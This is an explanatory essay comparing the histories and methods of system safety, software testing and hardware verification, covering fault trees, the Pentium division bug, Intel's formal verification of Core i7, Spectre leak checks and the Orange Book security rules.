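# Why system safety, software testing and hardware verification shared so few methods, and what that suggests for AI safety

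## The three communities and what each one checks

System safety, software testing and hardware verification are branches of engineering that check complicated systems before people depend on them. System safety engineers look for ways in which a missile, an aircraft or a chemical plant could hurt someone. Software testers run programs to find faults in them. Hardware verification engineers check the design of a chip before a factory makes it. All three groups want to know whether a system will do what it should, but they share few methods. Each built its own, along with its own conferences and standards, largely in the United States between the 1950s and the 2000s. People who work on AI safety now face a similar division of labour, so this history has some practical interest for them.

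*White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes an accident in England that illustrates the differences between the three communities well. A computer controlled the valves of a batch chemical reactor, letting in catalyst and setting the flow of cooling water that removed the heat of the reaction. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. When a signal showed that a gearbox was low on oil, the computer did this. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

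No component failed in this accident, and the program did what its authors had been told to make it do. Engineers separate verification, which is checking that a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that the specification describes what is wanted. The reactor's program would have passed verification. The instruction behind it needed validation and did not get enough. (Chip engineers often use "validation" for all checking of a design, one of several small traps for anyone who reads across these fields.)

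### System safety

System safety began with aircraft and took shape around missiles. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft in accidents that killed 8,547 people, and pilots got most of the blame. Many engineers in the industry doubted that the cause was so simple. Then came intercontinental missiles, which had accidents too but no pilots to blame. Within 18 months of the Atlas F fleet's entry into service, four of its 71 missiles exploded in their silos during tests. In one silo, the designers had chosen the elevator's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile, without considering that it would have to be lowered, still full of fuel, after a drill. On the first attempt to lower it, the drive mechanism failed in the last five feet. The missile fell, and the explosion widened the silo from 40 feet across to about 100.

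Until then, the Air Force had followed an approach called "fly-fix-fly": wait for an accident, find the cause and correct it. That was expensive for missiles and unacceptable for nuclear weapons. System safety engineers replaced it with hazard analysis, which they do while the design can still change. A hazard is a system state that can lead to an accident under unfavourable conditions. Hazard analysis means working out which states are hazardous, how they could arise and how to prevent them. For the reactor, the hazard is catalyst in the vessel without enough cooling.

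The best-known tool for this work is the fault tree. Ericson (1999) credits it to H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Telephone Laboratories, around 1961, while a Boeing manual on the method dates it to 1962. They devised it for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, to help prevent a launch that nobody had ordered. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and works down to its causes, joining them with an AND gate if all of them must occur or an OR gate if any one is enough. The reactor's tree has an AND gate at the top, which joins "catalyst present" and "cooling too low". An OR gate under "cooling too low" joins several possible causes: the water valve sticks, the supply fails, or the computer holds the valve nearly shut. If the causes are independent, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate and, when small, roughly add at an OR gate. The computer can hold the valve nearly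 shut without any part failing, and the tree includes that branch only if someone thinks of it.

That branch also distinguishes safety from reliability, which is the probability that a component or system performs its specified function for a given time. If a valve fails at a constant rate λ, its reliability over a time t is e^(−λt), so a valve that fails on average once in 100,000 hours has about a 92 per cent chance of lasting a year. The figure is useful to valve buyers but irrelevant to the gearbox alarm. Leveson points out that engineers who had foreseen the accident would have changed the design so that the water valve had to open before the catalyst valve, rather than calculating the accident's probability.

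The US military's standard for the field, MIL-STD-882, puts remedies of that kind first. Its current edition, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), grades each hazard by severity and probability. An accident that could kill someone or cost $10 million or more is "catastrophic", and if it is likely to happen sometime in the life of the system, the risk is "high". The standard then ranks five kinds of remedy. Designers should eliminate the hazard if they can, and otherwise change the design to make an accident less likely or less severe. Next come engineered safety devices, then warnings, and last signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The reactor's emergency instruction relied on an alarm, which belongs to the fourth kind.

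The Air Force's missile division issued the first system safety specification in 1962, which McAllister and Turner, in *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, identify as Exhibit 62-41. Minuteman was the first weapon with a formal system safety programme in its contract. Leveson dates MIL-STD-882 to June 1969, but the cover of the first revision, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), gives 15 July 1969. According to Smith (2008), in *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882*, the 1984 revision was the first to treat software in any detail. The standard is still in force, but DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in it and was considering whether to revise it or adopt a non-government standard instead.

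The engineers also wanted their own professional society. According to the International System Safety Society, its founders felt that existing professional bodies were not "sufficiently receptive and stimulating". The society's history gives two founding dates, 1962 and 1 December 1963. The second fits the other records better, since the list of presidents starts in 1963, the newsletter starts in January 1964, and the California charter dates from February 1964. Boeing and the University of Washington held the first system safety conference in Seattle in June 1965. About 300 people attended, and the program included the first technical papers on fault trees. The society's own conference series started in Denver in 1973.

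All this work depended on a single customer, the Pentagon, which both paid for it and bore the losses when systems were unsafe. The Pentagon had planned to use the Atlas F for at least ten years but retired it in under two, mainly because of safety deficiencies. As the customer, it could write the method into contracts, and from 1966 it did so for every development programme. The method also spread to NASA, which built a safety programme after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. NASA modelled the programme largely on the Air Force's and often used the same engineers and contractors.

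Elsewhere system safety remained obscure. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) attributes this partly to Cold War secrecy, which meant that few outsiders knew how the engineers worked. Other industries also had good reasons to use different methods. Airliner designs change slowly, so learning from past accidents works well. A nuclear plant can shut itself down when something goes wrong, which an aircraft in flight cannot do. Methods therefore differed within safety engineering, as well as between it and the other two fields.

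### Software testing

Programmers have always tested their programs, but testing only became a subject with its own books and meetings in the 1970s, and it developed slowly at first. A collection called *Program Test Methods* came out in 1973, but the computer scientist Wulf (1974), in *B 74-27 Program Test Methods*, warned that despite its title, it was neither a definitive text nor a catalogue of techniques from which a practitioner could choose. Glenford Myers's 1979 textbook, *The Art of Software Testing*, did catch on. Myers defined testing as running a program with the intention of finding errors, whereas many programmers had thought of it as a demonstration that the program worked.

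The difference matters because someone who sets out to show that a program works tends to choose inputs on which it does. Suppose a tester who follows Myers receives the reactor program. The tester reads the specification, chooses some inputs, works out what the valves should do in each case, and counts any mismatch with what the program does as a failure. To judge whether the tests are enough, the tester measures coverage, meaning how much of a design's code, states or listed scenarios the tests have exercised. One test of normal running and another with a sensor fault might execute every line of the program, which is full coverage by the simplest measure, without the fault ever occurring in the few moments after the catalyst goes in. Even if the tester tried that sequence, the program would pass, because the specification requires the valves to stay where they are and they do.

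The field is usually dated from a workshop on software testing and test documentation held in Fort Lauderdale in December 1978. *Workshop Report* (Miller, 1979) collects the session chairmen's views of the problems facing what was already called "the software testing community". The bibliography DBLP lists the workshop as the first in a series that included meetings at Catalina Island in 1982 and Banff in 1986 and 1988, and that became the International Symposium on Software Testing and Analysis (ISSTA) in 1993. ISSTA is now the leading research meeting on software testing. Software engineering as a whole has had its own conference, ICSE, since September 1975.

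The workshop's title included the word "documentation" because large customers wanted a record of what a supplier had tested. The standard that followed in 1983, IEEE 829, set out eight kinds of document, from the test plan to the final summary report. It did not specify how much testing was enough, which would have been difficult because programs and the consequences of their failures vary so much. A bug in a payroll system loses its users time or money until the supplier sends out a correction, and users have often borne much of that loss themselves. No organization played the Pentagon's role for software testing as a whole, though some customers, including the military, set their own requirements.

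Practitioners also had their own meetings. The Pacific Northwest Software Quality Conference (PNSQC) opened at a Hewlett-Packard site in Oregon on 26 September 1983. Most of its 13 speakers came from a handful of employers, including Boeing, Intel and Mentor Graphics, and the keynote speaker was from Mentor Graphics. Boeing had been using fault trees for twenty years, Intel made chips, and Mentor Graphics sold software for designing them. So the three fields had some employers in common. That makes plain ignorance a weaker explanation for the lack of sharing, though a company can employ all three kinds of specialist and still keep them in separate buildings. The list of employers doesn't show whether anyone at the conference discussed hazards or circuits.

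### Hardware verification

Hardware verification developed alongside the software engineers use to design chips, whose main conference, the Design Automation Conference, dates to 1964. Engineers begin a modern chip by writing a text description of what each storage element should hold after every tick of the clock. Programs then translate the description into logic gates and the gates into a layout. Each step can introduce errors, so engineers check the design along the way. Simulation runs the description on chosen inputs before the chip is made, much as a tester runs a program. Equivalence checking proves that two versions of a circuit, such as the description and the gates generated from it, compute the same outputs.

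The field's standards are mostly languages and libraries, whereas MIL-STD-882 sets out management procedures and IEEE 829 specifies paperwork. SystemVerilog, which became an IEEE standard in 2005, lets engineers write the design, the tests and the properties to check in a single language. The Universal Verification Methodology, or UVM, is a library of reusable parts for building simulation tests in SystemVerilog. The industry body Accellera released version 1.0 in 2011, and the IEEE adopted UVM in 2017. Design tools read these languages directly, so engineers can get a new checking technique as a feature of software they already have.

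Simulation can't test every input to a circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another. There are 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38, and at a billion trials a second, testing them all would take about 10^22 years. A faulty divider is also expensive, and in this field the manufacturer pays for a failure all at once. Harrison's *Floating-point verification* puts the charge to Intel for the faulty divider in its early Pentium processors at about $475 million.

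That gave chip companies a reason to take up formal verification, which means proving mathematically, usually with software, that a design or program satisfies a stated property for every input the proof covers. Model checking is its more automatic form. The software starts from a model's initial states, works out every state reachable in one step, then in two, and continues until it finds no new states. If any of those states violates the property, the engineer gets the sequence of steps that led there. A controller with only 40 bits of storage can have about a trillion states, so listing them one at a time soon becomes impractical. Later model checkers use Boolean formulas to represent whole sets of states, and by 1992 researchers were handling models with more than 10^20 states.

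If the reactor's controller were a chip, a verification engineer might specify that whenever the fault input is on, the valve outputs keep their values from the previous tick. A model checker could correctly prove this property for every reachable state, but the reactor would still overheat.

Model checking cannot verify some properties, such as the correctness of floating-point division. The floating-point standard defines the right answer in terms of real numbers, whereas a model checker works on strings of bits. For such cases engineers use theorem proving, in which a person guides software through a machine-checked proof. Harrison did this at Intel for the division and square-root algorithms of the Itanium processor.

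Researchers in formal verification have their own conferences, including Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design, which first met in 1996. But some of their ideas came from outside chip design. The founding papers on model checking, from 1981 and 1982, appeared at meetings on the logic of programs and on programming. One of the algorithms that Harrison credits with making automatic proof practical for hardware came from a 1990 conference on the safety of computer control systems, so these fields have shared at least some ideas.

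### Why chips suit proof

When Harrison wrote, in or after 2003, formal verification was common in the hardware industry, but in software it was widespread only in a few safety-critical niches such as avionics. His first explanation is that hardware is more modular. A chip has a limited number of wiring layers and signals have to arrive on time, so designers cannot connect everything to everything. They have to build in modules, which lets engineers prove things about one module at a time. No physical constraint stops a programmer from letting any part of a program alter any other. A chip also has a fixed number of storage bits, which limits its number of possible states. Most programs can claim more memory as they run, so the limit on their states is too high to help much.

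His second reason is automation, which probably matters more in daily work. Many questions about circuits reduce to Boolean logic, which software can often settle with little human help. Proofs about programs have usually needed an expert. Geller, in *Test Data as an Aid in Proving Program Correctness*, called them "long and tedious" and suggested using test cases to shorten them, so testing and proof were not completely separate even within software. A design team working to a deadline can run an automatic check every night, which it cannot easily do with a proof that takes a specialist three months.

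Harrison's remaining reason is economic: hardware errors often cannot be patched or worked around, and may force the maker to replace the part. This gives a hardware company a reason to pay for a proof, though it doesn't make the proof any easier. A software firm that can send out a correction next week has much less reason to pay for one.

Floating-point arithmetic was also an unusually easy place to start, as Harrison acknowledges, because a public standard already specified almost completely what many of the operations should do. Many systems have no such standard. For the reactor, someone would have had to write a specification first, and the one that was written left out what should happen when an alarm goes off just after the catalyst is added.

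| | System safety | Software testing | Hardware verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it checks** | Whether a whole system, people included, can reach a hazardous state | Whether a program behaves as expected on chosen inputs | Whether a chip design meets its specification before manufacture |
| **What counts as failure** | An accident, or a hazard left uncontrolled | A wrong result | A design error that reaches silicon |
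| **Who pays** | Crews, the public and the customer, at first the US military | Often the users, until a fix arrives | The manufacturer |
| **Main venues** | System safety conferences, from 1965 | Fort Lauderdale workshop, 1978; ISSTA under that name from 1993 | Design Automation Conference, from 1964; Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design, from 1996 |
| **Main standards** | MIL-STD-882, 1969 | IEEE 829, 1983 | SystemVerilog, 2005; UVM, 2011 |
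| **Question about the valve** | Could holding it still ever be dangerous? | Does it move when the specification requires? | Does the circuit obey the rule in every reachable state? |

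## The Pentium division bug and formal verification in chip design

The timeline only partly supports the usual explanation for why chip companies took up formal verification. According to that explanation, a design error in the divider of Intel's early Pentium chips cost the company $475 million, so Intel began proving its chips' arithmetic correct. If it is right, a single expensive failure can move a method from universities into industry.

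### How the Pentium divided

Intel released the Pentium in 1993. Its predecessor, the 486, worked out quotients one binary digit at a time. The Pentium produced two per step with a method called SRT, after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who each invented it in the late 1950s. SRT is long division in base 4, except that each digit of the quotient is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2.

With negative digits, a division can correct a guess that was too high without going back. Suppose someone divides 58 by 20 in ordinary decimals and guesses 3 for the first digit. Since 3 × 20 is 60, the remainder is −2. Ten times the remainder is −20, so the next digit is −1, and the answer is 3 − 0.1 = 2.9. Because a guess only has to be close, a chip can look it up in a table, using the first few bits of the remainder and the divisor. The Pentium used seven bits of the remainder and four of the divisor, which gave a table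 of 2^11, or 2,048, entries.

The guess can't be too far out, however. If p is the current remainder, d the divisor and q the digit from the table, each step computes

new p = 4 × (p − q × d)

and the method works only while p/d stays between −8/3 and 8/3. At the upper limit the right digit is 2, and 4 × (8/3 − 2) is 8/3 again, so the remainder stays in range. If the table supplies 0 instead, the ratio jumps to 32/3. No later digit is large enough to bring it back, and the rest of the quotient is wrong.

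The faulty Pentiums had this error. Intel's engineers had put 0 in the cells at the top and bottom of the table, which the divider was never supposed to reach, but they drew the upper boundary in the wrong place. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, read the table's contents from the pattern of transistors on a chip under a microscope and found that sixteen cells that should have held 2 held 0. Other choices in the table happen to keep the divider from reaching eleven of them, and it can reach the other five only after several unlikely steps in a row.

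Intel instead said in its white paper that the engineers had calculated the table correctly, but a script had dropped a few entries while copying it into the circuit. Shirriff doubts this because the missing cells match a mathematical error. To save time, the Pentium added up only the leading bits of the remainder before each lookup, so the lookup could land one cell too low, a difference of 1/8. To allow for this, the designers had to lower some of the table's boundaries by 1/8, but not the top one. Lowering the top one too produces the faulty table. Shirriff suspects that Intel's "script" was really the program that calculated the table, which would make Intel's account "technically true but misleading". The physical evidence favours Shirriff's explanation, since a random copying error would be unlikely to match a misplaced boundary so closely.

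The chip had a circuit for testing this table. It stepped through the addresses and reduced the contents to a checksum, which would expose a manufacturing defect. The flawed table passed because it held what the designers had intended.

The best-known example of the fault is 4195835 divided by 3145727. The answer is about 1.33382, but a flawed Pentium gives about 1.33374. In December 1994 Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* suggested that owners test their chips by doing the division in a spreadsheet and multiplying the result by 3145727. A flawed chip returns 4195579 instead of 4195835. The divisor is one less than 3 × 2^20, so in binary it is 10 followed by twenty ones. The fault occurs only with divisors of roughly this kind, which have certain leading bits followed by a run of ones. For numbers chosen at random, about one division in nine billion goes wrong.

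### What the $475 million paid for

Intel's testers had found the division error by June 1994. The company thought it trivial and quietly corrected the design. In October a number theorist, Professor Nicely, noticed incorrect reciprocals in his calculations on prime numbers, and the news spread through online forums to the trade press and then to CNN. Intel offered replacements only to customers who could persuade it that they needed the accuracy, which infuriated the others. On 12 December IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, and a week later Intel agreed to replace the chip for anyone who asked.

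Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter the error once every 27,000 years. IBM, which sold a competing processor, estimated once every 24 days. Gwennap found IBM's assumptions absurd and Intel's figure roughly reasonable, but also predicted that the replacement programme would probably cost less than $10 million. In January 1995 Intel announced a charge of $475 million. Shirriff found only one person, Nicely, who appears to have noticed the bug in real use. Intel therefore spent most of the money on restoring customers' confidence and very little on harm from wrong answers.

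This kind of loss is frightening for a chip maker because it grows with sales even if the error stays harmless. *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016), a talk by an Intel engineer, cites a 2003 analysis that put the cost of a similar bug reaching customers at $12 billion. Intel fixed the Pentium bug simply by filling all the unused cells with 2, which removed the jagged boundary and made the circuit about a third smaller.

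### Did the bug cause the adoption?

People at Intel have said that the division bug led the company to use formal verification. Harrison (2001), in *Formal verification of floating-point algorithms*, mentions high-profile errors such as this one and then writes, "Intel therefore uses formal verification". Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, write that proving arithmetic correct has been a focus at Intel "ever since" 1994. Advocates elsewhere also used the story. The magazine article *Computer-aided verification* (1996) opens with it, and engineers at ARM and Mentor still cited the bug's $475 million cost years later in *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking*.

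Intel was paying for research on formal verification before it knew about the bug. According to O'Leary's chronology, Intel and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry consortium, funded university work on verifying arithmetic circuits from 1990 to 1994, some of it led by Edmund Clarke and Randal Bryant. Bryant and Carl-Johan Seger also developed symbolic trajectory evaluation, which simulates a circuit using letters in place of numbers. It became Intel's main technique. Harrison traces the underlying idea, symbolic simulation, to papers from 1979 and 1985.

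Early in 1995, around the time of the $475 million charge, Intel set up a formal verification research group in its computer-aided design laboratory. Seger came first as a visitor and then as an employee. In 1995 and 1996 the group verified properties of individual blocks in the floating-point unit of the Pentium Pro, the next processor. Another arithmetic bug turned up in that chip in 1997, in the instruction that stores a floating-point number as an integer. By 1998 the group had verified the complete floating-point unit. Intel began production use of formal verification in 1999 with the Pentium 4.

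The new group's timing is unlikely to have been a coincidence. But the company still needed four years to reach routine use, which it spent building tools and trying them on a finished design. *Acceptance of Formal Methods*, written in 1996, credits the bug with having "galvanized verification efforts" but also gives more gradual causes. Automatic methods had been improving, successes were accumulating, and designers increasingly felt that conventional checking could not keep up. Checking a new microprocessor typically took as many people as designing it. These causes would have existed without the bug. The bug most likely brought adoption at Intel forward, though nobody can say by how many years.

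AMD, Intel's main competitor, had no such loss, yet it was using proof at about the same time. Thomas Lynch led the development of the arithmetic programs for AMD's K5 processor in 1994 and set a checking strategy that included proofs by hand and by machine. The surviving account doesn't give the month, so the strategy may or may not predate the publicity about Intel. *A Mechanically Checked Proof of the AMD5K86 Floating-Point Division Program* (Moore, Lynch and Kaufmann, 1998) describes the result. The proof used ACL2, the successor to a well-known academic theorem prover. The US defence research agency DARPA and the Navy had paid for part of ACL2's development. The British chip maker INMOS had verified microcode, the low-level programs inside a processor, in the 1980s. So chip companies could find reasons to try proof without a $475 million loss, although AMD had certainly seen what happened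 to Intel.

To divide by a number d, the K5 first estimates 1/d. It looks up a rough value in a table and improves it twice with the Newton-Raphson formula, which replaces an estimate s with s × (2 − s × d). If s is too small by a fraction e, the new estimate is too small by only e², so an error of one part in a hundred becomes one in ten thousand. The program uses the final estimate to work out four pieces of the quotient, then adds them up and rounds. The theorem in *AMD5k86 Floating-Point Division* is that the program returns the correctly rounded quotient for any two numbers in the chip's longest format, provided the divisor is not zero.

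Moore and colleagues state the limits of that theorem. They assumed that the chip's adder, multiplier and rounding circuit worked as described. AMD checked infinities and other special values by exhaustive testing. Russinoff reports in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance* that a proof for the square-root program on the same chip led to a change in the microcode. AMD then applied ACL2 to the floating-point units of a series of later processors, which suggests that it found the work worth paying for.

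### Symbolic simulation on a one-bit adder

Intel's technique is easiest to see on a circuit that adds two one-bit numbers. The circuit has two inputs, x and y, and two outputs, a sum bit s and a carry bit c. One plus one is 10 in binary, so in that case c is 1 and s is 0. An ordinary simulator needs four runs to cover the four possible inputs. A symbolic simulator needs one:

1. The engineer puts the letter p on input x and the letter q on input y. Each letter stands for either 0 or 1.
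2. The simulator works through the gates, combining expressions instead of numbers. The carry comes out as "p and q", and the sum as "p and not q, or q and not p".
3. The program compares each expression with the one in the specification and checks that they agree for every value of the letters.

If a designer mistakenly used an OR gate for the carry, the output would be "p or q". The program would report a case where this differs from the specification, such as p = 1 and q = 0.

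For two 64-bit numbers, one run with 128 letters replaces 2^128 ordinary runs. But the expressions can grow until the computer runs out of memory. Intel's tools store them as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that give equivalent expressions the same form, provided the letters come in the same order. The choice of order can determine whether a diagram stays small or becomes too large to handle.

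Engineers also use a value, X, which means "unknown". An AND gate with inputs 0 and X gives 0, because the unknown input can't affect the result, but with inputs 1 and X it gives X. To check one operation, an engineer can put X on every wire that should be irrelevant to it. If no X reaches the output, those wires are irrelevant, and the simulator can ignore most of a very large circuit.

Some operations are still too big to check all at once. In *Practical Formal Verification in Microprocessor Design*, Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2001) split the check of a floating-point adder into several hundred cases, based on the difference between the two numbers' exponents. They began with ordinary numbers, trying sums as simple as 1.0 + 0.0 to learn when each signal had to arrive, and introduced variables only later. They spent much of their time finding out what the circuit was supposed to do,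 because the documentation was often incomplete or out of date.

The results so far concern only bits and still have to be connected to arithmetic. The one-bit adder's outputs represent the number 2c + s, which equals p + q in all four cases. For wider adders, an engineer uses a theorem prover to show once, for any number of bits, that the bit-by-bit method of addition gives the sum of the two integers.

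O'Leary shows how such results fit together for a circuit that computes A × B + C. The circuit does what people do on paper when they split 34 × 12 into 34 × 2 plus 34 × 10. It breaks B into digits B₀, B₁ and so on, multiplies A by each of them, shifts and adds the products, and finally adds C. The engineers verify each stage separately by symbolic simulation. The theorem prover then joins the stages. If R is the circuit's output and each digit of B covers k bits, then

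R = Σ (A × Bₙ × 2^(kn)) + C

R = A × Σ (Bₙ × 2^(kn)) + C

R = A × B + C

The last line depends on the first stage having split B correctly, which the simulation established. Checking this chain by machine also guards against gaps between the stages, such as a case that every engineer thought someone else had covered.

Whether such a proof would have caught the Pentium bug depends on which explanation of the bug is right. If the table's boundary was mathematically wrong, an attempt to prove the division method correct would have failed at that boundary. If the table was right and a script dropped some entries, only a proof about the finished circuit would have helped. Harrison raised this problem in a mailing-list message of 29 November 1994, *NYTimes article on Pentium bug*, warning that verification might not have helped unless it was "very tightly coupled with the production process". Intel's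 later tools met that condition fairly well. They translated the designers' source code into the model used in the proof, and equivalence checking then tested whether the circuit diagrams matched the source code.

### The Core i7 project

Until the late 2000s, Intel mostly used proof as an extra check. Schubert's *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* describes it as a complement to the other checking of several Pentium 4 designs. For the Core i7, a team used proof as the main check for the execution cluster, the part of each core that does the computing. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009), is an unusually frank account of the project, including what it missed.

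Engineers normally used coverage-driven testing. They listed every interesting scenario they could think of and ran semi-random inputs until most of the scenarios had occurred, hoping to hit others that nobody had listed. Kaivola and colleagues say that this produces remarkably clean designs. But it is slow. A simulation of the whole chip ran at two or three clock cycles a second, while the physical chip ran at 2.66 billion. All the simulation that a large server farm did before manufacture covered at most a few minutes of the chip's running time.

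The execution cluster carried out more than 2,700 distinct microinstructions, the small steps into which a processor breaks a program's instructions. Intel started with separate teams for testing and proof. Partway through, encouraged by results on earlier chips, it wound down most of the testing. Engineers still used simulation for early basic checks, a moderate amount of stress testing and as a stopgap where proofs were late, but they dropped coverage-driven testing entirely. Five to eight people worked on the proofs at any one time, about twenty person-years in total. A testing team for such a cluster would have been about the same size or slightly smaller.

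For each microinstruction, the team wrote a specification of the correct result and proved that the circuit produced it. These proofs relied on assumptions about the rest of the chip. To justify the assumptions about signals inside the cluster, the engineers found conditions that are true when the chip starts up and stay true after every clock cycle. They needed about 800 of these conditions, largely because the design saved power by switching off the clock in idle parts of the circuit. They turned the assumptions about signals from outside the cluster into automatic checks, which ran during simulations of the whole chip and exposed many assumptions that were wrong or too strict. The team ran some of the proofs every night and all of them every week, so designers learned of most new errors quickly.

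Three bugs got past the team and into silicon, and Intel had to fix them before the chip reached production quality. Simulation of the whole chip caught two more that the proofs had missed.

| Bug | Where it came to light | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Storing certain data as a floating-point number wrongly signalled an event for negative infinity | Silicon | The specification allowed any behaviour in that case |
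| When two threads received a mode setting at the same moment, both ended up with the same one | Silicon | The team had not yet verified that logic when the design went to manufacture |
| Certain memory accesses across an address boundary raised the wrong kind of fault | Silicon | The cluster followed its agreed protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol was wrong |
| A floating-point flag went up when it should not have | Whole-chip simulation | The design and the specification had both inherited old behaviour that was meant to change |
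| Reading certain stored constants corrupted the flags of a later comparison | Whole-chip simulation | The team had not yet done the relevant proof |

Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five bugs to incorrect specifications and two to proofs that came too late. They take comfort that no bug escaped through a failure of the methodology itself. That is fair as a judgment of the mathematics, but it gives the method too much credit, because the method depends on a correct specification, just as the chemical reactor's controller did. Kaivola and colleagues suggest automatically checking the formal specifications against the reference model that the testers use. They think this would probably have caught at least two of the three specification errors.

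The execution cluster had fewer bugs in silicon than any other cluster on the chip. This is good evidence that proof can replace most testing of such a component, but weaker evidence that proof is better than testing. The clusters do different jobs, and this one suited the method unusually well because its pipelines were self-contained and two published volumes described what the instructions should do. Kaivola and colleagues claim only that the quality was "at least comparable if not superior".

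Their explanation of why Intel had to replace testing with proof, rather than add proof to it, is perhaps the most useful part for anyone trying to move a method between fields. When a team adds proofs to a full testing programme, the testers find most of the bugs first and get most of the credit. The few remaining bugs are in obscure parts of the design, so a small proof effort finds nothing new, a large one finds a handful, and managers conclude that neither was worth the money. Dividing one design between the two methods doesn't help much either, because testers rely on broad coverage to find problems nobody thought of and so still have to test the parts already proved correct.

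Formal proof began to justify its cost when it replaced testing for a whole component instead of adding to the cost of testing. Intel could do this because the team already had code and experience from earlier chips, along with "recipes" for particular kinds of circuit. According to O'Leary, many of Intel's arithmetic proofs in 2016 descended from those for the Pentium 4, and the cost of repeating a proof mattered more than the cost of doing it the first time. A company without this earlier work to draw on would have found the project much harder to copy.

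Intel itself had trouble spreading the method. In *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream* (2022), a presentation from Intel's graphics division, KiranKumar, Seligman and colleagues were still asking why adoption was so low. O'Leary's talk suggests one reason is that, outside arithmetic, engineers tend to describe what a design should do in English, tables and diagrams, which a prover cannot use directly. This uneven adoption is also evidence that the bug does not fully explain Intel's use of proof. An error anywhere in a processor could force an expensive recall, so fear of another $475 million charge should have encouraged proof throughout the chip, but proof became routine mainly in arithmetic, where the specifications were clear and the tools worked.

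### What Spectre exposed

In January 2018 researchers published two attacks on processors, Spectre and Meltdown. To save time, a modern processor starts on instructions before determining whether they should run, and discards the results if they should not. The attacks showed that a hostile program could still work out secret data from side effects of the discarded work, especially how long later operations took.

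Intel's proofs had not covered this, because they were about whether results were correct. Bar Kama and Kaivola illustrate the gap with the instruction that loads data from memory. Its specification is likely to say that an allowed access returns the data at the given address, while a disallowed one can return anything. Engineers call such cases "don't-cares" and welcome them because they let designers make the circuit smaller or faster. They are harmless for correctness, since nothing should use the result, but the result could be someone else's secret data.

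The same tools were good at finding this kind of problem. Computer security specialists had long asked where information could flow, and Bar Kama and Kaivola applied that question to the execution cluster by requiring that an operation's result depend only on its own inputs. In symbolic simulation, each variable's name records which wire it came from and when, so the engineers could check whether the expression for a result contained any variables other than the operation's own inputs. They did not need to say what the result should be, which helps when the specification allows any result.

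In a simplified example, a circuit can process either 16 or 8 bits at a time. It first processes the 16-bit hexadecimal value 215A. The next operation needs only 8 bits, so the circuit saves power by switching off the clock for the upper half, which still holds 21. If the specification leaves the upper half of the second result open, the circuit may output the old 21 along with the new data, exposing half of a value that the second operation should not have revealed. A correctness check would pass the circuit, because the lower half is right and the specification allows any value in the upper half.

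Bar Kama and Kaivola examined the roughly 2,000 operations, out of about 5,000, that send results over the main output wires. For 89.4 per cent, the specification fixed the whole result, so the existing proofs ruled out a leak. Most of the others passed the new check, and 2.2 per cent of the total failed. The engineers found the first real potential leak in less than a month and several different kinds within two months, all previously unknown. They reproduced the leaks in ordinary simulation, and Intel dealt with them before the design was finished.

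The work went quickly because specifications already existed for every operation in the execution cluster. The engineers did not examine the wiring that passes results directly from one operation to the next. The check also would not have found the Meltdown attack, because the circuits mainly responsible for it are outside the cluster.

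## The Orange Book and mathematical proof in computer security

The US military began paying for mathematical proofs about software in the early 1970s, about twenty years before Intel set up its verification group. The military wanted assurance that its computers would not leak secrets. In 1983 the Department of Defense required proof for its highest computer security rating, but very few products earned that rating.

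The problem arose with time-sharing systems, which let several people work at once from separate terminals and kept their programs and data in the same memory. Older computers had run one person's job after another's. Universities mainly needed to stop one program from overwriting another, but the armed forces also had to stop people from reading information they were not cleared to see. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, gives the example of the Military Airlift Command, which carried ordinary cargo and passengers but occasionally flew secret missions with the same aircraft and crews. It wanted to handle both on one computer, and some of the users would have no security clearance.

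Existing systems were nowhere near good enough for this. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, report that whenever teams of experts tried to break into one, they succeeded, even after expensive repairs. Major Roger Schell of the Air Force concluded that such trials could never prove a system secure, since one that survived might only have faced unimaginative attackers. In 1972 a panel Schell had commissioned estimated that the Air Force was losing $100 million a year because it could not safely keep information at different levels of secrecy on one machine. The panel proposed an $8 million research programme based on Schell's idea of a security kernel.

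### The kernel and its rules

A security kernel is a small program that sits beneath the rest of the operating system and decides every request to read or write data. It must be resistant to tampering, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse completely. An early demonstration kernel had only about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions. If the kernel works, the rest of the operating system can contain errors, or even hostile code, without leaking secrets. Separating the kernel from the rest of the system gave software some of the modularity that Harrison later thought had made chips easier to verify.

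To prove a kernel secure, someone first had to define security. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the Mitre Corporation, a research contractor, wrote the definition that prevailed. The Department of Defense (1985) later adopted a version of it in the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, better known as the Orange Book. It has two main rules:

- No read up: a program can read a file only if the program's security level is at least as high as the file's.
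- No write down: a program can write to a file only if the file's security level is at least as high as the program's.

A program normally has the level of the person using it. Suppose a planner at the airlift command is working at the Secret level:

| File | Level | Can the planner read it? | Can the planner write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo schedule | Unclassified | Yes | No |
| Route of a secret mission | Secret | Yes | Yes |
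| War plan | Top Secret | No | Yes |

The planner can write to a war plan but not read it. Writing moves information only upwards, so it doesn't threaten secrecy, though it could damage the plan.

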